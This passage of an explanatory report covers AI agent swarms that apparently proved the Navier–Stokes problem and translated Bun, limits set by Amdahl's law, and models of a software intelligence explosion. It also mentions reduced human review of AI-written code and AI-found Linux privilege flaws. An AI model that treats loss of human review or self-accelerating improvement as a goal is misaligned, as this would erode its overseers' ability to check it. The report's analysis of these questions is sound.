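The last row is again probably the most informative, but it is based on a different model doing a different kind of task. The new model may need far fewer or far more tokens for a day of mathematics. Even at the top of the range, a year of the agents' work would cost no more than many experts earn in a year.

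### The mathematics the proof built on

The agents' proof relies heavily on work by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. Most specialists were using computer simulations to look for singularities. This approach had produced a major result in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo showed that the Euler equations can break down inside a cylinder. But the fluid in the Millennium problem has no walls around it.

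In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that doesn't need simulations. He and Córdoba build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a new solution that has a singularity. By 2023, they had used this method to show that a forced version of the Euler equations can break down. The remaining step towards the Millennium problem was to keep the total force smooth, since the sum of infinitely many smooth forces may not be smooth.

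Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had also been trying to take that step. They worked together privately for about a year, with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they published proofs for three related sets of equations, including the forced Euler equations.

Buckmaster said that OpenAI had begun only after it received information about their work, and that almost nobody else was taking the same approach. He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and said he got no answer about training. He said he was not accusing OpenAI of using their data. He also alleged that Bubeck had wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor.

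OpenAI agrees that the rumours prompted its project, but says it only later realised they were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It acknowledges that the pair were first on the forced Euler equations and says its proofs differ significantly from theirs.

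The dispute also affects how much credit the agents deserve for the discovery. Even if OpenAI's account is complete, the rumour suggested that Millennium problems were now within reach of AI. If the pair's drafts influenced the model's training, people also supplied some of the ideas. In either case, two people solved a closely related problem first, using a handful of AI models rather than thousands of agents.

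### Has anyone confirmed the proof?

OpenAI published a 165-page proof together with a Lean version. Scientific American wrote that the Lean check "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. Lean can confirm that each step follows, but people still have to confirm that the statement it checked matches the Clay Institute's problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the institute's official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled that it had been solved.

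In the week of the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the institute had not accepted it. According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, the institute requires a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, stay published for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute therefore can't officially recognize the proof before late 2028. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

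### How much did the number of agents matter?

OpenAI has not reported a run in which a single agent tried the same problem, so the effect of using 10,000 agents can only be estimated. Brown thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, and gave multi-agent work less than a tenth of the credit.

In Patel's interview, Brown described a group of agents as a way to do more thinking without making people wait, for example, three years for an answer. He said a group is less efficient than one long line of thought because no single agent has all the context.

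Three years is roughly consistent with Ord's range for λ. With λ = 0.6, 10,000 agents work about 250 times as fast as one, so 88 hours of their work would take a single agent about two and a half years. With λ = 0.5 it would take one year, and with λ = 0.7 more than six. These figures assume that one agent could solve the problem at all, which is uncertain because some of Park and colleagues' teams finished a game that none of 64 single agents finished.

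An owner who can't run 10,000 agents would wait for a better model, though, rather than wait that long. 许, in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, a Chinese summary of the interview, reports that Brown had seen the difficulty of the mathematics that models could do rise about tenfold each year, measured by how long a human mathematician would need. The models had gone from school problems that take five seconds to olympiad problems that take about 100 minutes, and on this trend he expected the first Millennium problem to be solved around 2028. The proof came about two years earlier. The large group of agents may explain part of the difference, but so may an unusually good model.

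The Euler result is some evidence for Brown's view. It took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the upper estimate for Navier–Stokes, and it surprised the researchers. At least with this model, 100 agents were enough for a major result.

But the two runs are not a fair test of group size, because Navier–Stokes is a harder problem, and by then the agents had the Euler solution to build on and sometimes a better model. Agents within a group worked together, while each separate group was another attempt at the problem, and Lean could check whether any attempt had succeeded.

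Credit is also hard to divide between the model and the number of agents, because each may have been useless without enough of the other. A thousand times as many copies of a 2024 model would probably not have found the proof. If a single copy of the new model would have needed years to find it, the number of agents is the reason the result came in September 2026 rather than much later.

### Hundreds of papers and half a million lines of code

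Copies can also work on many problems at once. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. *AI #190*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the release as solutions to hundreds of maths problems. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI has warned that the others could contain errors, so not all 722 results are confirmed.

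If the problems are separate, this work needs much less coordination than the Navier–Stokes run, and checking is the harder part. If 300 of the manuscripts had no Lean proof and a mathematician needed two weeks to check each one, checking them all would take one person 600 weeks, or about 12 years. People also have to check the statements of the Lean proofs, as with Navier–Stokes, and decide which results are interesting.

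A much smaller group of agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into another programming language in 11 days. One engineer used about 50 workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for the job. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, so the agents translated an average of almost 49,000 lines a day, or nearly 1,000 per workflow each day.

If a programmer could translate and test 200 lines a day, the job would take one person more than ten years. Fifty programmers would take about 54 working days, even if they never delayed one another. The engineer had the result in a fifth of that time.

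The job suited a group of agents because nobody had to discover anything new. The old program showed what the new one should do, and different agents can work on different files. Agents can also check the new program against the old one, since both should give the same output. These tests can miss rare cases, so passing them doesn't prove that the two programs always behave alike.

### Do these results exceed humanity's ability?

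None of these projects comes close to outproducing all human workers. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote an average of about 35 billion tokens a day over the 88 hours, less than 0.2% of what Epoch estimated OpenAI could produce with GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI could probably run much larger projects, although the new model may need more computing power per token. The result also has limited practical value. A few days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that a solution would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*.

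The projects also show very little about who would win a conflict, because nobody was trying to stop the agents.

These results are more relevant to whether AI systems can get better results than any human organisation. The Bun translation was fast, but a software company could have done it with more time. The Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence, since mathematicians had failed to settle the problem for 90 years. Even by Patel's conversion, the agents did only about a seventy-fifth of the 300,000 years of work that Genewein and colleagues imagine for their group of experts.

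But no group of 30,000 well-coordinated experts ever tried. If Buckmaster is right, almost nobody was working on the approach that succeeded, so the agents outperformed only a small field of specialists. Genewein and colleagues' experts, limited to the technology of 2010, would also have had to develop Martínez-Zoroa's method themselves, whereas the agents could build on it. A fairer test would give the agents only the mathematics of 2010 and cover many fields that have no proof checker.

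## Which work does not go faster with more workers?

Fifty copies of an AI system can do the accounts of 50 bakeries in the time one copy needs for one bakery, but they can't make bread dough rise faster. Most large jobs include both kinds of work. Adding copies shortens the steps they can share, so the other steps take up a growing share of the total time, until they almost entirely determine how long the job takes.

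### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers with many processors. Suppose a job takes one worker one unit of time, and *N* workers can split a share *p* of it evenly among themselves. That share then takes *p* ÷ *N*, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *N*)

The table shows a job that takes one worker 100 days, 95 of which several workers could share (*p* = 0.95).

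| Workers | Speed-up | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 5.95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.1 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 20 | 5.0 |

Five days of this 100-day job have to happen in order, so even unlimited copies could make it at most 20 times as fast. Going from 1,000 copies to a million saves only a little over two hours.

Poor coordination matters less when a job has a ceiling like this. With λ = 0.6, 10,000 copies would do the shared part about 250 times as fast as one copy. The whole job would go 18.6 times as fast, compared with almost 20 times if the copies coordinated perfectly.

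The ceiling depends heavily on *p*. It is 10 if workers can share 90% of the job and 100 if they can share 99%. For a real research project, hardly anyone could say which figure is closer, so the law is more useful for showing that there is a limit than for calculating it.

Amdahl's law describes the effect of adding workers, not of making them faster. If the last five days consist of thinking, copies that think ten times as fast can finish in half a day. But if those days are spent waiting for cells to grow in a dish, neither more copies nor faster ones will help. The law also applies only to a single job, not to many separate ones.

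### Developing a drug

Drug development shows how the limit works in practice. The figures below are invented round numbers for a drug that takes ten years.

| Stage | Years now | With unlimited copies | With unlimited copies, laboratories and hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (choosing a target, designing molecules, analysing results) | 2 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2 | 2 | 1 |
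| Trials in people | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Approval and manufacture | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 5 |

Unlimited copies alone make the process only 1.25 times as fast. With all the laboratories and hospitals it wants, the company can test many molecules at once and recruit patients sooner, which doubles the original speed. But if doctors can't tell whether the drug works until patients have taken it for a year, the trial lasts at least a year. Researchers also need the results of a small safety trial before giving the drug to thousands of people.

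The copies could help more by choosing better drugs to test. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, and better reasoning raises this to five in ten. The same number of trials would then yield five times as many new drugs, but a patient who needs a particular drug would still wait eight years for it.

These delays limit how far ahead of people the copies can get, but they don't put the copies behind, because a human company has to wait for the same trials. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence should be perhaps ten or more times as fast as a large group of experts. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup is impossible on any problem where the experts spend more than a tenth of their time on waiting that the copies can't avoid.

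### When one input is scarce

Economists have a more general version of this argument. They call two inputs *complements* if more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A baker who doubles her flour but keeps the same small oven can't bake much more bread.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, apply this to software. In their model, lines of code go into files, files into *commits* (saved bundles of changes), and commits into *pull requests* (proposed changes that other developers review). Pull requests go into projects, and projects into *releases*, the versions that developers publish for users. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with more work, such as review. If the earlier output grows by a factor *A* and the other work stays the same, then

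output of the next stage grows by a factor of (*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

Here *θ* is the percentage by which output rises when the earlier stage supplies 1% more. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is below 1, the inputs are complements, and even an infinite supply from the earlier stage raises output by only a limited amount. When *σ* is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with *θ* in place of *p* and *A* in place of *N*.

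Demirer and colleagues found that *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25 fit their data best. With these values, doubling the input from one stage raises the output of the next by 43%. A tenfold increase in input raises it by 59%, and even infinite input would add almost nothing more. Amdahl's law with the same weight *θ* would allow a fourfold increase. One reason for the difference is that under Amdahl's law, a programmer who saves time on writing can spend it on reviewing, while this calculation keeps the work at each later stage fixed.

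The losses add up over several stages. In the fitted model, an infinite supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, while an infinite supply of pull requests, which come later in the process, would raise them by about 32%. A tool that helps a little at a late stage can therefore raise releases more than one that helps a lot at the start. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and they fitted it only to data on autocomplete, the oldest of the tools they studied.

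### What has happened in software

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of each kind of tool about half a year after adoption.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
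|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Added together, the three tools raised commits by about 180% and releases by 30%, but the figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents. Without agents, the increase in commits is about 145%, still almost five times the increase in releases.

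Several app stores had a surge of new apps from mid-2025, but the total time users spent on new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the four stores studied. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have been slow to find them.

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as a busy period was starting. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, also made 23% more commits in the long run, but that increase is far too small to explain the effect of AI on commits.

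*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the review stage at a single company, following 802 of its developers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's main estimate is that AI accounts for a 1.46-fold increase, and some of its other methods give lower estimates.

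The company's number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew only by half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues did not measure releases or what customers gained, so their study can't show how much the company's final output rose. It does show that human attention became scarce. The company was an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Even there, the gain was 44% in newer code and only 12% in older code, and the 12% gain could be due to chance.

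### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to the whole economy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, rather than a separate species. They distinguish four stages, which are inventing a method, building products with it, early adoption of those products, and the slower changes that organisations make to use them well. Better models speed up invention, but much of the pace after that depends on how quickly firms reorganise, regulators approve risky uses, and users find out where a product fails.

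In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expects these changes to take decades rather than months or years. His most recent statement responds to a chart showing how much Anthropic has automated its own AI research. He wrote that automating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither is the same as faster progress. He expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify, leaving people with the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define. People would therefore remain a bottleneck even if AI did every such task. He thinks this is good because it gives them a chance to oversee the work.

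Narayanan gives the example of software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need people and ship products only moderately faster. Demirer and colleagues' results fit this well. There is also some evidence that AI can speed up more than individual tasks. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Salvaggio writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published report.

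The two software studies differ on how much learning from use matters. He et al. found that developers' output rose by about 12% when they first adopted AI and kept rising as they used it more, reaching about double after nine months. They compare this with office computers, which raised productivity only once firms had changed how they worked. Demirer et al. attribute most of the growth in their data to better models. The effect for early users of Claude Code rose sharply when a stronger model came out. He et al. could not separate the two explanations, because new models arrived as developers' use of AI grew.

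The company's experience also suggests that adoption doesn't always take decades. The share of its pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% in little more than a year. But a software company with no limit on AI spending is about the easiest place for fast adoption. A hospital that wants to replace a doctor's judgement would face many more obstacles.

In his speech *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He doesn't expect any single laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work.

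### Can copies get round the bottlenecks?

The most direct reply is that many experiments can run at the same time. This is already common, and it works even for some experiments that people normally do one after another. Suppose a chemist wants the lowest of 1,024 temperature settings at which a reaction starts, and each test takes a month. If she tests the middle of the remaining range each month and discards half of it, she needs ten months. With 31 tests at once, she can narrow the range to 32 settings in the first month and find the answer in the second. With 1,023 tests at once, she needs one month.

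She has cut the time to a tenth, but she needs about 100 times as many tests and can't finish in less time than a single test takes. Copies of an AI system can plan all 1,023 tests, but someone still has to supply the equipment and materials.

Better reasoning could plausibly reduce the number of experiments needed, as in the drug example, since a good scientist wastes fewer experiments than a poor one. But any estimate of how many experiments a large group of copies would save in medicine is a projection, and the software studies don't help to make one.

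Simulation can replace some physical tests, at least where scientists already understand the physics well. The agents in Kim's study found the best methane-storing materials in a database without making any of them. But a chemist would still have to make a chosen material and check that it behaves as predicted. Nobody can yet simulate a whole human body well enough to replace a drug trial, and building such a simulator would require a lot of data from real people.

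The best-supported reply is that copies can take over review and management. At He and colleagues' company, AI review replaced part of human review, and the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. However, this measure misses many defects and doesn't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. Less human review also doesn't always mean that AI has taken over the reviewing. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

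Taking over even a small remaining step can make a large difference. If copies can share 95% of a job and then take over four fifths of the rest, the maximum speedup rises from 20 times to 100 times. Similarly, in Demirer and colleagues' model, each hour of human review can approve a certain amount of AI work, so if reviewers can trust the work enough to approve ten times as much per hour, that stage can produce ten times as much. If the work needs no review, people no longer limit that stage. Genewein and colleagues add that the tasks still left to people become economic bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them. That pressure could also lead companies to remove human review before the AI reviewers are good enough.

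Managers are harder to replace on present evidence. In the Avalon-M1 experiments, copies managed a few other copies, but in the Navier–Stokes project, people chose the problems and moved agents between them. A company may also need a person to take legal responsibility for a decision, even if a copy could make it well.

Copies could design robots to do the physical work, but this is mostly projection, and Genewein and colleagues leave progress in robotics out of their report. Even with a good design, factories would have to build the robots. If the world had a million suitable robots and the number doubled every year, it would take ten years to reach a billion. Robots could then run far more experiments at once, but they could not make cells grow or patients recover any faster.

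### Work with few physical steps

Mathematics, software and cyber operations have hardly any physical steps beyond running computers, so by Amdahl's law, adding copies could speed up work the most in these fields. The strongest results so far come from these fields, but copies can also test their work automatically there, so the results are a poor guide to what copies could do in medicine or manufacturing.

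In mathematics, people can delay recognising a result without delaying the result itself. More copies of an AI system cannot shorten the Clay Institute's two-year wait before it recognises the Navier–Stokes proof, but other mathematicians and other copies can build on the proof in the meantime.

Software has few physical steps, but much of it has to fit into organisations and satisfy customers, which takes time. A company that translates an old program for its own use can avoid most of these delays, but one that sells a new accounting system to hospitals can't.

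In cyber operations, human bottlenecks slow defenders more than attackers. Genewein and colleagues cite a project in which an AI system found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could give a user forbidden privileges, and drafted repairs. Linux maintainers then have to review such repairs, and the owners of millions of computers have to install them. An attacker who finds the same flaws can use them without approval from a reviewer, customer or regulator.

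## Could copies doing AI research speed up their own improvement?

AI research is another field with few physical steps. A copy can think of a new way to train a model, write the code, run an experiment and read the result without anything leaving the data centre. If the idea works, the company can use the better software to run more copies, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and those copies can look for the next improvement.

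How fast the world would change depends largely on how strong this loop is. If it is weak, the population of copies grows quickly but fairly steadily, about as fast as companies can buy chips and find better methods. If it is strong, a company whose copies had just caught up with its researchers could have a far larger or smarter population within a year or two, using hardware it already owned. Researchers call this a *software intelligence explosion*.

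Even the first generation of such copies would be a very large research staff. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of people, while *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

### A model of the loop

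Most studies use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *L*^*λ*

Here *A* is the level of the software, for example the amount of AI work one chip can do, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *λ* is the parallelisation exponent. The new quantity, *β*, measures how much harder each gain becomes once researchers have found the easy ones. If *β* is 1 and the research staff stays the same size, software improves by the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth has halved by the time it is twice as good.

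Copies change this because their number depends on the software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* and dividing both sides by *A* gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

If *λ* is greater than *β*, growth speeds up as the software improves, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *λ* is smaller, each doubling takes longer. The table shows an example of each.

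| Doubling of the software | *λ* = 1.40, *β* = 1.01 | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 6.0 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 7.9 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 44 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 163 months |

In the first case, which comes from Chan and colleagues, progress after about 17 months would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. In the second case, which uses a *λ* typical of the estimates for groups of agents, the same improvement would take more than 13 years.

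The second case is probably too pessimistic, because it lowers *λ* without changing *β*. Researchers mostly estimate the ratio of the two, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew, so a lower *λ* would imply a lower *β*. With *λ* = 0.6 and the same ratio as in the first case, *β* would be about 0.43. Progress would still accelerate, but would take about three years to become ten times as fast.

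In the first case, the doublings shorten so quickly that the software would become infinitely good after about 19 months. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. He shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time for one round of the loop shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is already longer than the third doubling in the table. A company could improve an existing model instead of training a new one, or find ways to train faster, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either would help.

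Ord also points out that this version of the model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since the copies only become more numerous. He regards the model as something of a lower bound because the copies could also improve their own abilities. Chan and colleagues extend the equation to more capable copies by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, which they call potentially questionable.

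### What the published models assume

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) starts at the point where AI systems do all AI research. By Naam's account, doubling the number of researchers in their illustrative model doubles the number of papers, so *λ* = 1. Progress then accelerates if *β* is below 1.

Naam objects that Chan and colleagues assume an even larger effect, in which doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software progress by about 2.6 (2 to the power of 1.40, their value for *λ*). A value above 1 means that researchers help one another more than they hinder one another, but Jones's model normally caps *λ* at 1.

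The value is an average from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which covers three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of *λ* ÷ *β* range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the three subfields extend well below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers. The supply of chips grew over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from hardware. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and those improvements would make the loop stronger.

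The experiments with groups of agents don't directly show that 1.40 is too high, because they measured agents working on one task for hours or days. Researchers across a field can work on different problems and build on each other's results for years.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also consider hardware and the wider economy in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* Better AI can help design chips and earn money to buy more of them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that several such loops can together produce acceleration even if none could alone. Loops that run through chip factories take years, though, while a company can use better software almost immediately.

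Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions the basic equation because it treats research labour as a single quantity. If that were right, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If this is implausible, so is the idea that enough copies of a mediocre model could always replace a better one.

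Tadepalli's own model therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much research a chip can do on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. Very efficient copies are little help if people still have to do a tenth of the work, as Amdahl's law shows. But if copies can do every task and become no more efficient, the company only spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

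For each kind of progress, Tadepalli estimates a return that must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency, which lowers running costs (0.45 to 2.52). Growth accelerated in 49% of simulations that drew values from these ranges. It accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Efficiency is therefore the more likely bottleneck, although the model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments.

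Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough today, when people still do much of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Doubling research effort has brought about one doubling of software efficiency, since both have roughly tripled each year.
2. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
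3. So the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort again, which takes a gain of about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is probably too high, but even if it is right, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point. They conclude that the loop of AI speeding up its own improvement doesn't yet sustain itself.

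However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If each of the first eight points had added 3% to research effort and each of the last eight had added 15%, productivity would also have risen about fourfold, and the loop would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising, but they have no measurements of how fast.

An acceleration might also make AI systems much better at mathematics, programming and improving algorithms, where a computer can check the answers, without improving them as much at other work. By Amdahl's law, the acceleration might end quickly if AI made only some training steps cheaper.

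### Can more researchers make up for a fixed number of chips?

AI researchers have to test most of their ideas, and that takes computing power. If a company gained a million researchers but no additional chips, each of them could run very few experiments.

The effect on progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, between researchers and chips. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, for example by choosing them more carefully, and progress accelerates whenever *λ* is greater than *β*. If it is below 1, chips are the bottleneck, and progress could accelerate indefinitely only if *β* were negative, meaning that each gain made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find a negative *β* implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then accelerate progress indefinitely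 by themselves.

To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek responded as the price of computing changed relative to wages. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They analysed the data in two ways:

- If what counts is the total amount of computing power for research, *σ* is 2.58, so researchers and chips can easily replace each other.
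- If what counts is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, *σ* is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The results differ because a unit of computation became cheaper relative to wages, while full-size experiments grew so much that their cost rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If computing is priced by the unit, they were replacing people with something that had become cheaper, but if it is priced by the full-size experiment, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

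More efficient software would not remove this limit, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and full training runs by the same factor. Copies might overcome the limit by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, a company can run 1,000 tests with the computing power it would have used for one. Researchers can already predict some results from very small models, according to Chan and colleagues, but they may learn little from other small experiments about what works at full size.

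The data are too weak to decide between the two views. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divide their computing power, from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. It implied that research used a third as much computing power as training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimates of *σ* if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second.

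Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. This experiment would be cheaper if teams got AI agents instead of extra people. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

### What the companies have measured

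Most of the available figures come from the companies themselves. The table lists several figures that Chan and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues, and Naam take from company reports.

| Company | Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development led by Claude | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August |
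| OpenAI | Share of research computing used to run coding agents | Up 100-fold in about six months to July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Tokens used per researcher | Up 124-fold |
| OpenAI | Experiments run per researcher | Up 1.6-fold |

Chan and colleagues describe Anthropic's 26% figure as the share of work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. But Naam notes that Claude completed no research tasks with full autonomy in the same data. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of tasks, while people set the direction and stepped in when it went wrong. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

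Anthropic has said it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. METR later estimated a doubling, but only for well-specified tasks. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace if the parts people still did took most of the time.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for human direction. Naam reports that without human help, OpenAI's models completed only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 15 minutes. Based on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on general tests, he would have expected that success rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He acknowledges that the tasks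 are different, but concludes that real AI research is much harder than the benchmarks suggest.

Naam also emphasises the contrast between tokens and experiments. If the number of experiments kept rising with tokens at the same rate, doubling it would take about 1,200 times as many tokens, so running more copies would do very little to increase it.

However, the number of experiments isn't the same as progress. The agents may have helped researchers choose better experiments, or used their tokens to write code that made each one more useful. A shortage of chips could also have limited the number of experiments, however many ideas the agents had. If so, the figures are evidence for the experiment bottleneck but provide little evidence about the quality of the agents' research.

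### Is the loop too weak?

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself without human help eventually, but doesn't expect this improvement to keep accelerating without a major conceptual breakthrough. He thinks full automation wouldn't be enough, because the copies would face the same diminishing returns as people.

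His estimate is much more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose 9% is about three fifths of the required 15%. Much of this difference could be due to how much AI helps researchers. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, whereas Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. With the survey's figures, the gain per index point would be only 2 to 4%, and the loop would be about 3.5 to 7 times too weak. Most of those workers probably don't do AI research, though, so the figure for a leading laboratory could be higher.

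A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress. Suppose each 1% improvement in software eventually leads to another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on. The total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5%, so the loop multiplies every improvement from people or new chips by 2.5. If the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, it adds only 11 to 25%.

Chan and colleagues accept that the loop has not reached the threshold, but expect the gap to keep narrowing as AI takes over more research. Their expectation is the main answer to Naam, because an estimate based on today's systems doesn't show how strong the loop will be when copies can do whole projects. Cunningham and colleagues report one sign of improvement. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next with its researchers' decisions, models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos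 Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Here again a company is assessing its own product, and choosing the next step is only part of research.

Naam himself notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Highly accurate forecasters gave 8%. Others expect a much larger speedup much sooner. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

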